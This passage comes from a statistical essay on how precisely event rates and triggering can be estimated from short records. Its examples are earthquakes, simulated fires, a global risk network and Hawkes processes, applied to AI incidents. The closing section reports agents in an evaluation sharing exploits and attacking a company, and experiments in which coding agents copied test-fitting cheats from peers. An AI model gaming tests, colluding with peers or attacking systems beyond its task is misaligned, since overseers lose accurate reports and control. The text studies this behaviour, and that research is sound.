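The coefficient of variation has a similar problem. A bursty process has a high coefficient of variation because of a few very long gaps, which a short record usually misses. A gap longer than the record can't appear in it as a complete gap. *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (2024) gives a ceiling of about $\sqrt{n-1}$ for the value measured from $n$ events, so five events can show a coefficient of variation of at most about 2, even if the true value is 5. *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences* (2016) proposes a measure that removes this effect of record length, but no adjustment can recover the long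 gaps that a particular record missed.

If the measured $c$ is too low, using it in $c/\sqrt{n}$ makes the rate look more precise than it is. The low value also makes the next event look more predictable than it is.

### The evidence from earthquakes

Earthquakes are a good test of these methods because there is a physical reason for them to recur regularly, and geologists have spent decades fitting renewal models to short earthquake records. The dates in these records come from trenches dug across faults and from layers of disturbed sediment in lakes.

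Ellsworth and colleagues simulated earthquake records from a Brownian model with a coefficient of variation of 0.5. With 3 to 10 events, the estimates of both the average gap and the coefficient of variation were very uncertain. They then fitted the model to 37 real sequences, ranging from tiny tremors to a magnitude 9.2 earthquake. The estimated coefficients ran from about 0.1 to above 0.9, with a mean of 0.44. Simulated sequences of the same lengths, all with a true value of 0.5, were spread out about as much, so the apparent differences between faults could be due to chance. They proposed 0.5 as a provisional value for every fault. Pooling the sequences is reasonable when no single one is long enough, but it assumes that the faults are alike.

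Parsons (2008), in *Monte Carlo method for determining earthquake recurrence parameters from short paleoseismic catalogs*, argues that standard maximum-likelihood methods need at least 10 to 15 gaps to reliably determine the shape of the distribution. He cites the earlier simulations as showing that ten events narrow the coefficient of variation only to between about 0.2 and 0.8, a range that covers both strong regularity and near-randomness.

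His alternative is a brute-force search. The analyst picks a type of distribution, then tries average gaps from ten years to ten times the observed average, combined with coefficients of variation from 0.01 to 0.99. For each combination, a computer draws five million random sequences of earthquakes and keeps only those with one earthquake within the possible dates of each known event and none in between. The combinations that match most often are the most likely. This in effect computes a likelihood by simulation, and it accounts for uncertain dates and incomplete gaps without special formulas.

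Parsons tested the Monte Carlo method on 100 artificial records of five events each, drawn from an exponential distribution with an average gap of 341 years. The simple average of the gaps was 28% too short, while the mean of the Monte Carlo results was 6% too long and their median 8% too short. He attributes the shortfall in the simple average to the lopsided distribution, in which most gaps are shorter than the mean, but that doesn't seem to fully explain it. The average of complete, independent gaps is unbiased however few there are, and even the median five-gap average is only about 7% too short. A 28% shortfall across 100 records is too large to be chance, so it may partly reflect how the test handled the ends of each record. The Monte Carlo method may still be useful for very short records with vague dates, but this test probably exaggerates its advantage.

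No method can show how regular the gaps between events are when the record has too few events. The record at Whittier, on California's Elsinore fault, has two earthquakes. In Parsons's search, every coefficient of variation from 0.1 to 0.99 was almost equally likely, with the most likely value less than twice as likely as the least.

The southern Hayward fault, near San Francisco, has a record of eleven earthquakes about 150 years apart. Their most likely dates look regular, but the dates are so uncertain that Parsons thought he probably couldn't use the record to tell a pattern from a Poisson process. When he assumed exponential gaps, the 95% range for the average gap was 90 to 340 years. When he assumed a Brownian model with a coefficient of variation of 0.2, the best-supported value in his search, the range was 140 to 190 years. The second range is a fifth as wide, as $c/\sqrt{n}$ would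 predict, and nearly all of the extra precision comes from assuming the gaps are regular.

Even a well-documented sequence can give a misleading forecast. Parkfield, on the San Andreas fault, had earthquakes of about magnitude 6 in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The average gap was 22 years, so the next was due in about 1988, but it came in 2004, about 16 years late. *Recurrence of large earthquakes* (Zöller, Hainzl and Holschneider, 2010) recounts this history and uses small earthquakes, of which Parkfield had more than a thousand, to try to make up for the shortage of large ones. Its model links the relative frequency of small and large earthquakes to the regularity of the large ones. In a simulated fault history of 40,000 years, the model's estimate came close to the true coefficient of variation early on. For Parkfield, it gave a clearly higher value than studies of the large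 earthquakes alone. Using small earthquakes adds information, but the gain depends on the physical model that connects them to large ones.

### Long records and uncertain dates

Lake sediments provide longer records. *Periodic, random or clustered?* (2020) compiles them from around the world and resamples real and artificial records to find how many events are needed to estimate the coefficient of variation reliably. Most records from tectonic plate boundaries have values of 0.5 to 0.7, which means fairly weak regularity. Records from plate interiors look random or clustered. Moernaut, Van Daele and colleagues (2018) interpret two Chilean records with up to 35 events as roughly regular in *Lacustrine turbidites reveal a quasi-periodic recurrence of great and giant earthquakes*.

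*Occurrence of major earthquakes is as stochastic as smaller ones* (Ghazoui, Grasso and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion from lake sediments in Nepal that record 50 earthquakes in 6,000 years. The gaps between the earthquakes have a coefficient of variation of 0.90 and fit a Poisson process with some clustering. Over 49 gaps, a Poisson process typically gives a coefficient within about 0.14 of 1, so 0.90 is consistent with one. The record is long enough to make a true value of 0.5 very unlikely, but too short to distinguish 0.85 from 1.

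The same researchers compared records worldwide and found that those with fewer events tend to look more regular, with a correlation of 0.59 between the number of events and the coefficient of variation. The small-sample bias would produce this pattern, but the type of site could also contribute. A trench usually records one fault, while a lake can record shaking from several, and *Periodic, random or clustered?* notes that a coefficient near 1 may come from adding several sources together. If the longest records tend to come from lakes, this mixing could explain some of the correlation.

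Uncertain dates push the estimate the other way. If each date has an independent error with standard deviation $s$, the measured gaps have a variance of about $c^2\mu^2 + 2s^2$. With a true coefficient of variation of 0.3 and dating errors of 30% of the average gap, the measured value is about 0.52. Kempf and Moernaut (2021), in *Age Uncertainty in Recurrence Analysis of Paleoseismic Records*, simulated both problems together. Too few gaps made the events look too regular and vague dates made them look too irregular, so some combinations gave the right answer by accident. It follows that an analyst who improves the dates in a short record could make the estimate worse. (Events missing from a record also obscure its pattern.)

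Neely and colleagues object to the renewal assumption that each earthquake resets the fault completely. Under that assumption, it is a coincidence that the longest known gap on the Mojave section, 304 years, came immediately before the shortest, 45 years. In their alternative model, an earthquake may release only part of the strain, so a long quiet period can lead to two earthquakes close together. Shuffling the order of the gaps changes their model's estimates but not a renewal model's. One striking pair of gaps is weak evidence for either account, though partial release is physically plausible.

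### Whether a pattern is plausible for AI incidents

A renewal model with memory needs something that each event resets. For AI, the closest equivalent to strain on a fault is probably complacency. After a serious failure, a company may fix the flaw and monitor its systems more closely, then gradually relax, which could make its failures somewhat regular. But an incident at one company doesn't necessarily make another more careful, so the pattern would apply mainly within a single company, and perhaps only to one kind of failure. Detecting a shape parameter of 1.5 would take about 30 gaps between such failures.

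Release schedules could also make incidents follow a pattern. If developers release new AI models every few months and each release brings new flaws, incidents could arrive in waves. The risk would then depend on the time since the last release rather than since the last incident. A renewal model ignores release dates, but an analyst could include them in the statistical model directly.

Combining incidents from many companies would hide most patterns. If 200 systems each failed exactly once a century, at unrelated times, a ten-year record would contain about 20 failures. The variance of that count would be 90% of the Poisson value, so the combined record would look almost random even though each system fails at regular intervals.

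The 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues counted in large public databases would be enough to estimate a Weibull shape with a relative standard error below 1%. But those incidents are about ten hours apart on average, and their dates are accurate to the day at best. Many of the dates record only when an incident was listed. The gaps would therefore largely reflect how journalists and editors work, including any delay in reporting.

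A Poisson process is therefore a sensible starting point for serious AI incidents, although there are too few incidents to confirm it. An analyst should assume that the gaps have a coefficient of variation below 1 only with evidence that some mechanism spaces incidents out. With five incidents in ten years, the analyst should report the Poisson error of 45% rather than the 18% calculated from the observed gaps, and should expect a larger error if incidents come in bursts.

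## The simulation study that measured precision against record length

For simple processes, a formula gives the error of an estimate. When events can set off other events, the error is much harder to derive. Researchers can instead choose the true parameters of an imaginary process, simulate many records of it, estimate the parameters from each record and measure how far the estimates miss. Lin, Moussawi and colleagues (2017) did this for fires spreading through an artificial city in *Limits of Risk Predictability in a Cascading Alternating Renewal Process Model*. The errors shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the record length, as theory predicts. But even the shortest records contained dozens of fires, so the results don't cover records with only five or ten events.

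### How the fire model works

An alternating renewal process switches between two states, such as working and broken, and stays in each for a random time. The Cascading Alternating Renewal Process extends this to a network, where a failure in one place can cause failures nearby.

In the fire version, each house is working, burning or being rebuilt. Each time step represents a day, in which a working house may catch fire, a burning house may stop burning, and a house being rebuilt may return to use. A house can't catch fire while it is being rebuilt.

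The model has four parameters: $\alpha$ for fires that start inside a house, $\beta$ for fires that spread from neighbouring houses, $\delta$ for putting fires out and $\gamma$ for rebuilding.

Each house also has two scores, $N$ for catching fire and $M$ for recovering from it, which stand for an expert's assessment of the house. Lin and colleagues describe these scores as likelihoods, but in their formulas a higher score makes the event rarer, so $N$ works as a measure of fire resistance. Large, widely spaced houses have an $N$ of 0.4, medium houses 0.3 and small, tightly packed houses 0.2.

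If a working house has $m$ burning neighbours, it gets through one step without catching fire with probability

$$P(\text{no fire}) = N^{\alpha} \times (N^{\beta})^m = N^{\alpha + \beta m}.$$

The first factor is the chance that no fire starts inside the house, and each burning neighbour contributes another factor of $N^\beta$. With the study's values of $\alpha = 0.008$ and $\beta = 0.012$, a medium house has a 1.0% chance of catching fire in a step when no neighbour is burning and 3.8% when two are. In each step, a burning house stops burning with probability $1 - M^\delta$, and builders finish rebuilding a house with probability $1 - M^\gamma$. On average, a medium house burns for about 26 steps and takes about 52 to rebuild.

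The likelihood of a whole record is the product of these probabilities over every house and every step. For $H$ houses and $T$ steps, its logarithm is

$$\ell(\alpha,\beta,\gamma,\delta) = \sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\ln P\big(s_i(t-1) \to s_i(t)\big),$$

where $s_i(t)$ is the state of house $i$ at step $t$. A house that stays as it was contributes a probability close to 1, and a house that changes state contributes a small one. Lin and colleagues scanned the possible parameter values for the combination that made the record most probable. The procedure had a good deal of help, because it used the correct model, the map of the city and every house's exact scores. Only the four parameters were unknown.

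Anyone repeating the study should use 0.008 for $\alpha$. The text prints 0.08, but one of the study's tables lists 0.008, and the ignition rates in another fit only that value. For a large house, $-0.008 \ln 0.4$ is 0.0073, the rate in the table. (The *Author Correction* of 2018 concerns the acknowledgements.)

### How the errors shrank

The main experiment used a city of 56 houses: 8 large, 16 medium and 32 small. Lin and colleagues simulated 50 separate histories at each of seven lengths, doubling from 100 steps to 6,400. They estimated the four parameters from each history and compared the estimates with the true values.

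The average error was close to zero, so the estimates were not consistently too high or too low. Their spread fell steadily as the records grew, with a slope close to −0.5 on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, as the square-root rule predicts. Lengthening a record from 100 steps to 6,400 should therefore cut the spread to about an eighth.

The table shows the errors for the longest records. The relative errors are calculated from the standard deviations that Lin and colleagues report.

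| Parameter | What it controls | True value | Standard deviation of estimates | Relative error |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $\alpha$ | Fires starting inside | 0.008 | 0.00053 | 6.6% |
| $\beta$ | Fires spreading | 0.012 | 0.00037 | 3.1% |
| $\gamma$ | Rebuilding | 0.016 | 0.00026 | 1.6% |
| $\delta$ | Putting fires out | 0.032 | 0.00070 | 2.2% |

To compare these figures with the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule for a constant rate, we need the number of events, not steps. Lin and colleagues don't report how many fires occurred, but their parameters put limits on it. If fires never spread, each house would burn about once every 180 to 200 steps, which gives 1,950 fires in 6,400 steps. If every house caught fire again as soon as it was rebuilt, there would be about 4,100. The true number must be between these, and 2,500 is a plausible round figure.

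Nearly every fire in a long record goes out and leads to a rebuilding, so there are about as many of each as there are fires. With 1,950 to 4,100 events, the rule gives an error of 2.3% to 1.6%, and with 2,500 it gives 2%. The measured errors for $\delta$ and $\gamma$, 2.2% and 1.6%, fit this well. (In theory the two should be almost equal. Fifty histories measure each error only to within about 10%, but the gap is still a little larger than chance would usually produce.)

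By the same calculation, a short record of 100 steps contains at least 30 fires on average, enough to estimate a simple rate to within about 18%. Fires were this common because Lin and colleagues chose high rates to generate enough changes of state. They point out that a real house burns for far less time than it takes to rebuild.

The study confirms the square-root rule for records with dozens to thousands of events. That is still useful, because the rule is strictly a result about very large samples, and it wasn't obvious how large a record it would need when the causes of fires are hidden. But extending the line down to a handful of events would be a mistake. Even at 100 steps, the slope implies an error of about 50% for $\alpha$. With five fires, the most probable value of $\alpha$ or $\beta$ would often be exactly zero, and a standard error would be a poor guide to the range of plausible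 values.

Lin and colleagues also varied the size of the city from 28 houses to 448, using records of 1,600 steps and 20 histories for each size. Although they present size as a measure of the system's complexity, the larger cities gave more precise estimates, because a larger city has more fires but the same four parameters. Sixteen times as many houses should produce roughly sixteen times as many fires and cut the errors to about a quarter. Estimates also became more precise when the researchers made fires more common without adding houses.

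This gain depends on knowing how the houses differ. If each house had its own unknown ignition parameter, the analyst would have to estimate it mainly from that house's fires, and adding houses would help very little.

### Telling fires that start inside from fires that spread

The errors for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are larger because the record shows when a house caught fire but not why. Only the sum $\alpha + \beta m$ affects the chance of a fire. Suppose that every working house had exactly two burning neighbours at all times. The record would then determine only $\alpha + 2\beta$. The true values of 0.008 and 0.012 give 0.032, but so do 0.016 and 0.008, or 0.032 and zero, so even a very long record couldn't show whether fires spread at all.

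In practice the number of burning neighbours varies, and this variation is what makes it possible to separate the two causes. But it can take a great many fires. Suppose a record contains 1,000 fires in houses with one burning neighbour and another 1,000 in houses with two, and that all houses have the same score. Each group gives a rate with an error of 3.2%:

$$\alpha + \beta = 0.020 \pm 0.0006, \qquad \alpha + 2\beta = 0.032 \pm 0.0010.$$

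Subtracting the first from the second gives $\beta = 0.012 \pm 0.0012$, an error of 10%. Doubling the first and subtracting the second gives $\alpha = 0.008 \pm 0.0016$, an error of 20%. If investigators had established the cause of every fire, they would have found that about 650 started inside, and the error for $\alpha$ would be 4%. Just 25 fires known to have started inside would give as precise an estimate of $\alpha$ as these 2,000 unexplained ones.

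Fires with no burning neighbour are especially informative because they must have started inside the house. In the simulated city, many of these probably came from the large houses, which stand further apart. A dense district where something is always burning has almost no such fires.

How much the confusion matters depends on what the estimates are for. The errors in $\alpha$ and $\beta$ tend to go in opposite directions, so the total number of fires barely changes. Lin and colleagues checked this by simulating the city with $\alpha$ one standard deviation too high and $\beta$ one too low, and then the reverse. The largest error in the number of fires or the time houses spent in each state was just under 2%.

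So an analyst can forecast the number of fires without knowing what causes them, as long as the city keeps burning in the same way. But the number of fires that would remain if firebreaks stopped them from spreading depends on $\alpha$ alone, and the estimate of $\alpha$ still has an error of 6.6% after some 2,500 fires.

The same problem would arise with AI incidents. A person might discover a harmful use of a chatbot independently or copy it from a news story about an earlier incident. The large public databases average about one incident every ten hours. If one incident can inspire others for weeks, there are no quiet periods from which to estimate how many would happen without imitation. Finding the causes of even a few dozen incidents could therefore be more useful than adding thousands of unexplained ones.

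### From burning houses to global risks

The fire model grew out of an attempt to describe real events. Szymanski and colleagues (2015), in *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, modelled 50 risks from the World Economic Forum's 2013 report on global risks, such as severe income disparity, water crises and cyber attacks. Each risk is either active or inactive. An inactive risk can become active by itself (governed by the parameter $\alpha$) or because a connected risk is active ($\beta$), and an active risk can end ($\gamma$).

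The forum had asked more than 1,000 experts to rate each risk's likelihood over the next ten years from 1 to 5 and to name pairs of connected risks. Szymanski and colleagues rescaled each average rating $L$ to between 0 and 1 with $p = (L-1)/4$. They treated two risks as connected if at least one expert had named the pair, which gave 515 links, or about 21 per risk. The chance that a risk stays inactive for a month has the same form as in the fire model, $(1-p)^{\alpha+\beta m}$, where $m$ is the number of connected risks already active. The chance that an active risk ends is $(1-p)^\gamma$.

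The researchers then used news reports, academic articles and Wikipedia to decide whether each of the 50 risks was active in each of the 156 months from January 2000 to December 2012. This gave them 7,800 data points.

*Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network* (Niu, Moussawi and colleagues, 2018) extends this history to 2016 and explains its labels. Some come from monthly statistics, such as a US unemployment rate above 7.5%. Others come from a single yearly figure applied to all twelve months. Wars, epidemics and financial crises count as active from beginning to end, but those dates can be debatable. For example, the researchers dated the end of the "War on Terror" to 2007 because the British government stopped using the term.

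These choices affect the number of events as well as their dates. If unemployment hovers around 7.5%, a monthly threshold can split one period of high unemployment into several. Some risks also overlap. Niu and colleagues note that some large cyberattacks are also major data thefts, so one incident can activate both risks.

### How many events the 7,800 data points contain

This model's parameters depend on how often risks start and end. A risk that stays inactive for 13 years supplies 156 data points but no events. Szymanski and colleagues don't say how many changes of state the history contains, but the likelihoods they report allow a rough estimate.

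Suppose every risk had the same monthly chance of starting. If $A$ risks start during $K$ inactive risk-months, they contribute about

$$-A\left[\ln(K/A) + 1\right]$$

to the log-likelihood, and endings contribute a similar term. The fitted models have 11 to 14 risks active at a time, so the record should contain about 1,900 active risk-months and 5,900 inactive ones. Forty starts would then contribute −240 and forty endings −194, for a total of −434. The researchers' own model with identical risks has a log-likelihood of −437.1. (It also allows for spreading, but this makes little difference to the count.)

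The 7,800 data points therefore contain only about 40 starts and 40 endings. The estimate of the overall rate at which risks start should have a relative error of about 16% by the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule.

Niu and colleagues reached a similar figure by simulation. For the 2013 list of risks, about two thirds of their simulated estimates had errors of no more than 18.1% for how risks start and 8.7% for $\gamma$, which governs how they end. Because $\gamma$ is an exponent, a small error in it causes a larger error in the chance that a risk ends. A typical active risk has about a 2% chance of ending in any month, and changing $\gamma$ by 8.7% in either direction moves that chance to about 1.5% or 3%.

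### The evidence that risks spread

Szymanski and colleagues tested whether a record with only about 40 starts can show that one risk sets off another. They fitted a second model with $\beta$ fixed at zero, so that risks could start only by themselves. Its best log-likelihood was −420.1, compared with −415.6 for the full model, so the history is about 90 times as probable under the model with spreading.

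An extra parameter always improves the fit a little, and a likelihood-ratio test allows for this. The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood, or 9.0. If risks didn't spread, a value that large would occur in about 0.3% of records, so the researchers rejected the simpler model at the 1% level.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. A statistic of 9.0 puts the estimate of $\beta$ about three standard errors above zero, so its relative standard error is about a third. Including spreading also lowers the estimate of $\alpha$ from 0.91 to 0.365 per decade. The ratio implies that about 40% of the starts, or 16, were internal. *Evolution of the Global Risk Network Mean-Field Stability Point* (Niu, Moussawi and colleagues, 2017) puts the internal share at about a quarter when the model runs long enough to settle.

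The test deserves less trust than its 0.3% suggests, because Niu and colleagues (2018) compared their model with 60 alternatives. Picking the best of many models on one record makes that model look better than it is, and the likelihood-ratio test doesn't correct for this.

The experts also gave their opinions after most or all of the events had happened, since the history runs to the end of 2012 and the ratings come from the forum's 2013 report. An expert who had just lived through the financial crisis would naturally connect bank failures with unemployment. The links then help the model explain the same events that suggested them.

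This problem applies even more to the ratings. Using them improved the log-likelihood from −437.1 to −420.1, nearly four times the improvement from adding spreading. Szymanski and colleagues take this as a sign that experts are excellent at estimating the probability of a risk over ten years. The improvement could equally have come from the experts remembering which risks had been active. Testing their foresight would require events from after 2013.

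A shared cause, such as a financial crash, could also start several economic risks over the following months without any of them causing another. The model doesn't include shared causes, so it would probably attribute many of these starts to spreading.

The strength of the evidence changed between versions of the study. In an earlier draft under the same title, Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2013) reported log-likelihoods of −501.7 with spreading and −503.8 without. That gives a statistic of 4.2, and a value at least that large would occur by chance in about 4% of records. The formulas for the model without spreading are the same in both versions, but its log-likelihood rose by more than 80. The researchers most likely revised the history in between.

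Spreading between global risks is plausible on general grounds, and the data are consistent with it. But about 40 hand-labelled starts seem to me too few to estimate how much of the danger comes from spreading.

### What refitting simulated histories can measure

Lin and colleagues tested how precise the global risk model's forecasts could be. They treated the fitted parameters as true and simulated histories of 10, 20, 40 and 80 years. For each length they estimated the parameters from 125 histories. They then ran the model forward 20 times with each set of estimates and compared the average number of risk onsets with the number from the original parameters.

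To get a margin of error, the study set aside the 39 cases with the largest errors and used the range of errors in the other 86 (69%), which is roughly one standard error in either direction. This range narrowed as the histories and the forecasts grew longer.

In 2018 Niu and colleagues applied a similar procedure to the forum's lists of risks for 2013 to 2017. They concluded that the error in the parameters was "bounded by ±20%" and that they had enough historical data to support their findings. But they had already excluded the worst third of the estimates, so the ±20% is closer to a standard error than a limit. A 95% range would be about twice as wide.

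There are still strong reasons to use simulation. Nobody can rerun the years from 2000 to 2012 to see how much the estimates would vary. Lin and colleagues say the variance is hard to derive by algebra for their model, and simulation avoids that derivation. It estimates the variance for the actual network and record length, and it accounts for causes that nobody observed. It can also reveal parameters that the data can't separate, as it did with $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

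The method is also useful before any data exist. Someone designing an AI incident database could simulate ten years of plausible reports and check whether they are enough to estimate the quantities of interest. If the estimates are poor even when the model is exactly right, estimates from real data will probably be worse.

Szymanski and colleagues also tested how much errors in the experts' ratings would affect the results. They made ten sets of ratings by moving each average randomly within one standard deviation. The fitted parameters changed by no more than 1.4%, and the average number of active risks by no more than 3%. This suggests that random disagreement among experts has little effect, but the test doesn't cover errors that the experts share, such as overrating risks that have recently been in the news.

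The main limitation is that every artificial history is generated from the fitted model, so all of the model's assumptions hold in it. Refitting the model to these histories measures sampling error, which is the variation due to chance when the model is right, but can't show whether the model is wrong.

In the earlier example of flaws that each cause one incident or three, the true standard error was 0.35, but the Poisson formula gave 0.22. Simulating records from the fitted Poisson process would also give about 0.22, no matter how many records the analyst generated, because none would contain a flaw that causes three incidents.

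Finding a mistake like this requires comparing the simulated histories with the real one. Niu and colleagues made this comparison in 2018 for the number of risks active in each month. In the most extreme month, the real number was 1.82 standard deviations from the model's average with spreading and 2.67 without it. They conclude that the model with spreading matches history much better.

This is the right kind of check, but the result is weaker evidence than it looks. In the 2015 study, the number of active risks has a standard deviation of 3.7 with spreading and 2.7 without. Any given month will usually be less surprising under a model that predicts a wider range. The study also covered 156 months. If they were independent, we would expect about one to fall more than 2.67 standard deviations from the average even if the simpler model were correct. They aren't independent, because a typical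 risk stays active for about four years, so it is hard to say how surprising the extreme month was.

Changing the definitions affected the estimates much more than sampling error did. In 2017 Niu and colleagues fitted the model to the forum's 2013 list of 50 risks and to its 2017 list of 30, for which they relabelled the earlier history and added new events up to August 2017. From the older list to the newer one, $\alpha$ rose by 74%, $\beta$ more than doubled and $\gamma$ fell by 30%. The researchers explain that many risks in the newer network switch on and off, while most in the older one stay in one state. Much of the difference must come from the choice of risks and labels, because about three quarters of the newer history covers the same years as the older one, though the world may also have changed.

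Long-range predictions are even more sensitive to such choices. Szymanski and colleagues simulated how long a chain of risks would last if no new risk could start by itself. In the 2013 draft, a chain begun by the least contagious of five highlighted risks had about a 3% chance of lasting more than 100 years. In the 2015 version, the corresponding chain had more than a 1% chance of lasting over 800 years. Both figures are based on 13 years of history. Refitting histories simulated from the draft's model would not have shown how much revising the model could change the answer.

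## Events that trigger other events, and models with many parameters

A hundred independent events are enough to estimate a constant rate to within about 10%. If earlier events triggered half of them, the error rises to about 20%, because a few large clusters could account for much of the count. To learn which kinds of incident trigger which others, an analyst has to estimate many more parameters from the same hundred events, and most of those estimates will be very poor.

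### The Hawkes process

The standard model of events that trigger others is the Hawkes process, in which each event raises the rate of further events for a while. Laub, Taimre and Pollett (2015), in *Hawkes Processes*, give earthquakes, gang violence and bank defaults as examples. In the most common version, the rate at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t \mid H_t) = \lambda_0 + \sum_{t_i < t} \eta\, b\, e^{-b(t - t_i)}.$$

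Here $\lambda_0$ is the background rate. Each past event immediately raises the rate by $\eta b$, and the increase then fades at a speed set by $b$. Over all future time, one event directly triggers $\eta$ further events on average, and $\eta$ is called the branching ratio.

Laub and colleagues describe the process as a set of family trees. Background events arrive independently, and every event then has a random number of children, with a mean of $\eta$. If $\eta$ is 0.5, a background event has on average 0.5 children, 0.25 grandchildren and so on, so the average family has two events, including the background event. In general, the average family has $1/(1-\eta)$ events, and a fraction $\eta$ of all events have a parent. If $\eta$ reaches 1, each event has one child on average and the average family size is infinite.

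### How triggering raises the number of events needed

The family picture also gives the dispersion index. Let $S$ be the size of a family. It consists of one background event plus a complete family for each child, and the number of children has a Poisson distribution with mean $\eta$. So $\mathbb{E}[S] = 1 + \eta\,\mathbb{E}[S]$, which gives the average of $1/(1-\eta)$. The variance of a Poisson number of independent families is $\eta\,\mathbb{E}[S^2]$, so

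$$\mathbb{E}[S^2] - \mathbb{E}[S]^2 = \eta\,\mathbb{E}[S^2], \qquad \mathbb{E}[S^2] = \frac{1}{(1-\eta)^3}.$$

Families start at rate $\lambda_0$. Over a long period $T$, the number of events therefore has a mean of $\lambda_0 T\,\mathbb{E}[S]$ and a variance of $\lambda_0 T\,\mathbb{E}[S^2]$. Dividing the variance by the mean gives the dispersion index,

$$D = \frac{\mathbb{E}[S^2]}{\mathbb{E}[S]} = \frac{1}{(1-\eta)^2}.$$

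The relative standard error of the average rate is then $\sqrt{D/n}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, and a target error of $\varepsilon$ requires

$$n \approx \frac{D}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

| Branching ratio | Average family size | Dispersion index | Events for a 25% error | Events for a 10% error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 25 | 156 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 64 | 400 |
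| 0.8 | 5 | 25 | 400 | 2,500 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 1,600 | 10,000 |

Counting families instead of events would correct only part of the problem. At a branching ratio of 0.5, 64 events make up about 32 families, but they are worth only 16 independent events because the families vary so much in size. At 0.8, about 45% of background events trigger nothing at all, yet the average family has five events, so a few very large families make up much of the record. (If the analyst wants only the rate of new outbreaks, and can tell which incidents belong together, those 32 families give it to within 18%.)

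The table assumes that every event is equally likely to trigger others. Suppose instead that one incident in ten gets heavy news coverage and inspires five copies on average, while the other nine inspire none. The branching ratio is still 0.5, but the dispersion index is now 13 instead of 4, and reducing the error to 25% takes about 208 events.

The rule $n \approx D/\varepsilon^2$ applies beyond the Hawkes process to any process whose dispersion index settles at a fixed value over long periods, including the renewal processes and insurance claims discussed earlier. For some processes, the index never settles. *Functional Limit Theorems for Hawkes Processes* (Horst and Xu, 2024) proves that the usual large-sample theory can fail when the branching ratio is exactly 1. *A Class of Markovian Self-Reinforcing Processes with Power-Law Distributions* (Bulanchuk, Koay and Romani, 2025) describes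 bursty processes whose average gap between events is infinite. The estimated rate of such a process would keep drifting down towards zero as the record grew.

### Estimating the branching ratio

To use the rule, an analyst needs an estimate of $\eta$. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, get one by rearranging the formula for the dispersion index. They divide the record into windows of equal length, count the events in each and calculate

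$$\hat\eta = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\text{mean count}}{\text{variance of counts}}}.$$

Ten yearly counts with a mean of 10 and a variance of 40 would give an estimate of 0.5 for $\eta$. But ten counts are far too few to estimate a variance well. By the standard chi-square interval, which is rough here, the true variance could be anywhere from 19 to 133. $\eta$ could then be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.73, and the number of events needed for a 25% error could be anywhere from 30 to 213. If investigators had established what triggered each of the same 100 incidents, the range for $\eta$ would narrow to about 0.36 to 0.64.

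Shorter windows provide more counts, but they cut outbreaks in two, so the estimate is too low. In their main simulation, Hardiman and Bouchaud had about 4,500 windows with some 20 events in each. An analyst of serious AI incidents will have far less data.

Even very large records can leave the branching ratio $\eta$ unclear. An earlier study of price changes in a US stock-index future estimated it at about 0.65 for 2010. Hardiman and Bouchaud got similar values with windows of 10 to 30 seconds, but their estimate rose towards 1 as they lengthened the windows. Long windows also include slow changes in trading activity, which the formula counts as triggering.

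Shared causes can also make events look as if they triggered one another. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023) fits a Hawkes model to a database of cyberattacks. Including the dates when software vulnerabilities became public could halve the estimated degree of self-triggering. Many attacks that seemed to follow from earlier attacks may instead have followed from the same vulnerability.

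The error of the average rate depends on the amount of extra variance, not its source. With a dispersion index of 4, the same precision requires four times as many events as it would if incidents were independent, whether they trigger one another or share a flaw. But the source matters a great deal for prevention, as it did for fires that spread and fires that start inside a house, because stopping copycats won't prevent incidents that share a flaw.

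### Whether AI incidents trigger one another

Some clustering is likely. A flaw in one widely used model can cause failures in many products at once, and people can copy a harmful use they read about. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can also influence each other when they share files or messages.

This last kind of influence has already played a part in a serious incident. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how a group of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents shared exploits on a hidden message board, and at least one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. Anderson cautions that it isn't yet clear how strong this influence is. The agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so some might have joined the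 attack anyway.

Experiments can separate the influence of other agents from an agent's prior inclination to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted a cheat in a shared record of teammates' work and varied what else the agents could see.

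Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. With GPT-4.1, the share of agents that cheated rose from 9% when the record held no accepted cheat to 86% when it held one. The increase was smaller with GPT-5.6 Terra, from 17% to 58%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

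Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Each agent could see the latest work of six neighbours. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents gave warnings, it rose only to 12%. Overall, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest cheated 2% of the time. On a second problem, no agent cheated.

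The team experiments are strong evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating, because Vaid controlled which agents saw one. The network results are harder to interpret. Each network had 191 agents besides the planted ones, so 11% is about 21 cheaters. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so at least 15 of the 21 cheated without having seen a cheat. Seeing honest agents fail may be one reason, since 14% of agents in a follow-up experiment cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test. An analyst who had only the dates of the cheats would probably mistake some of these independent cheats for triggered ones.

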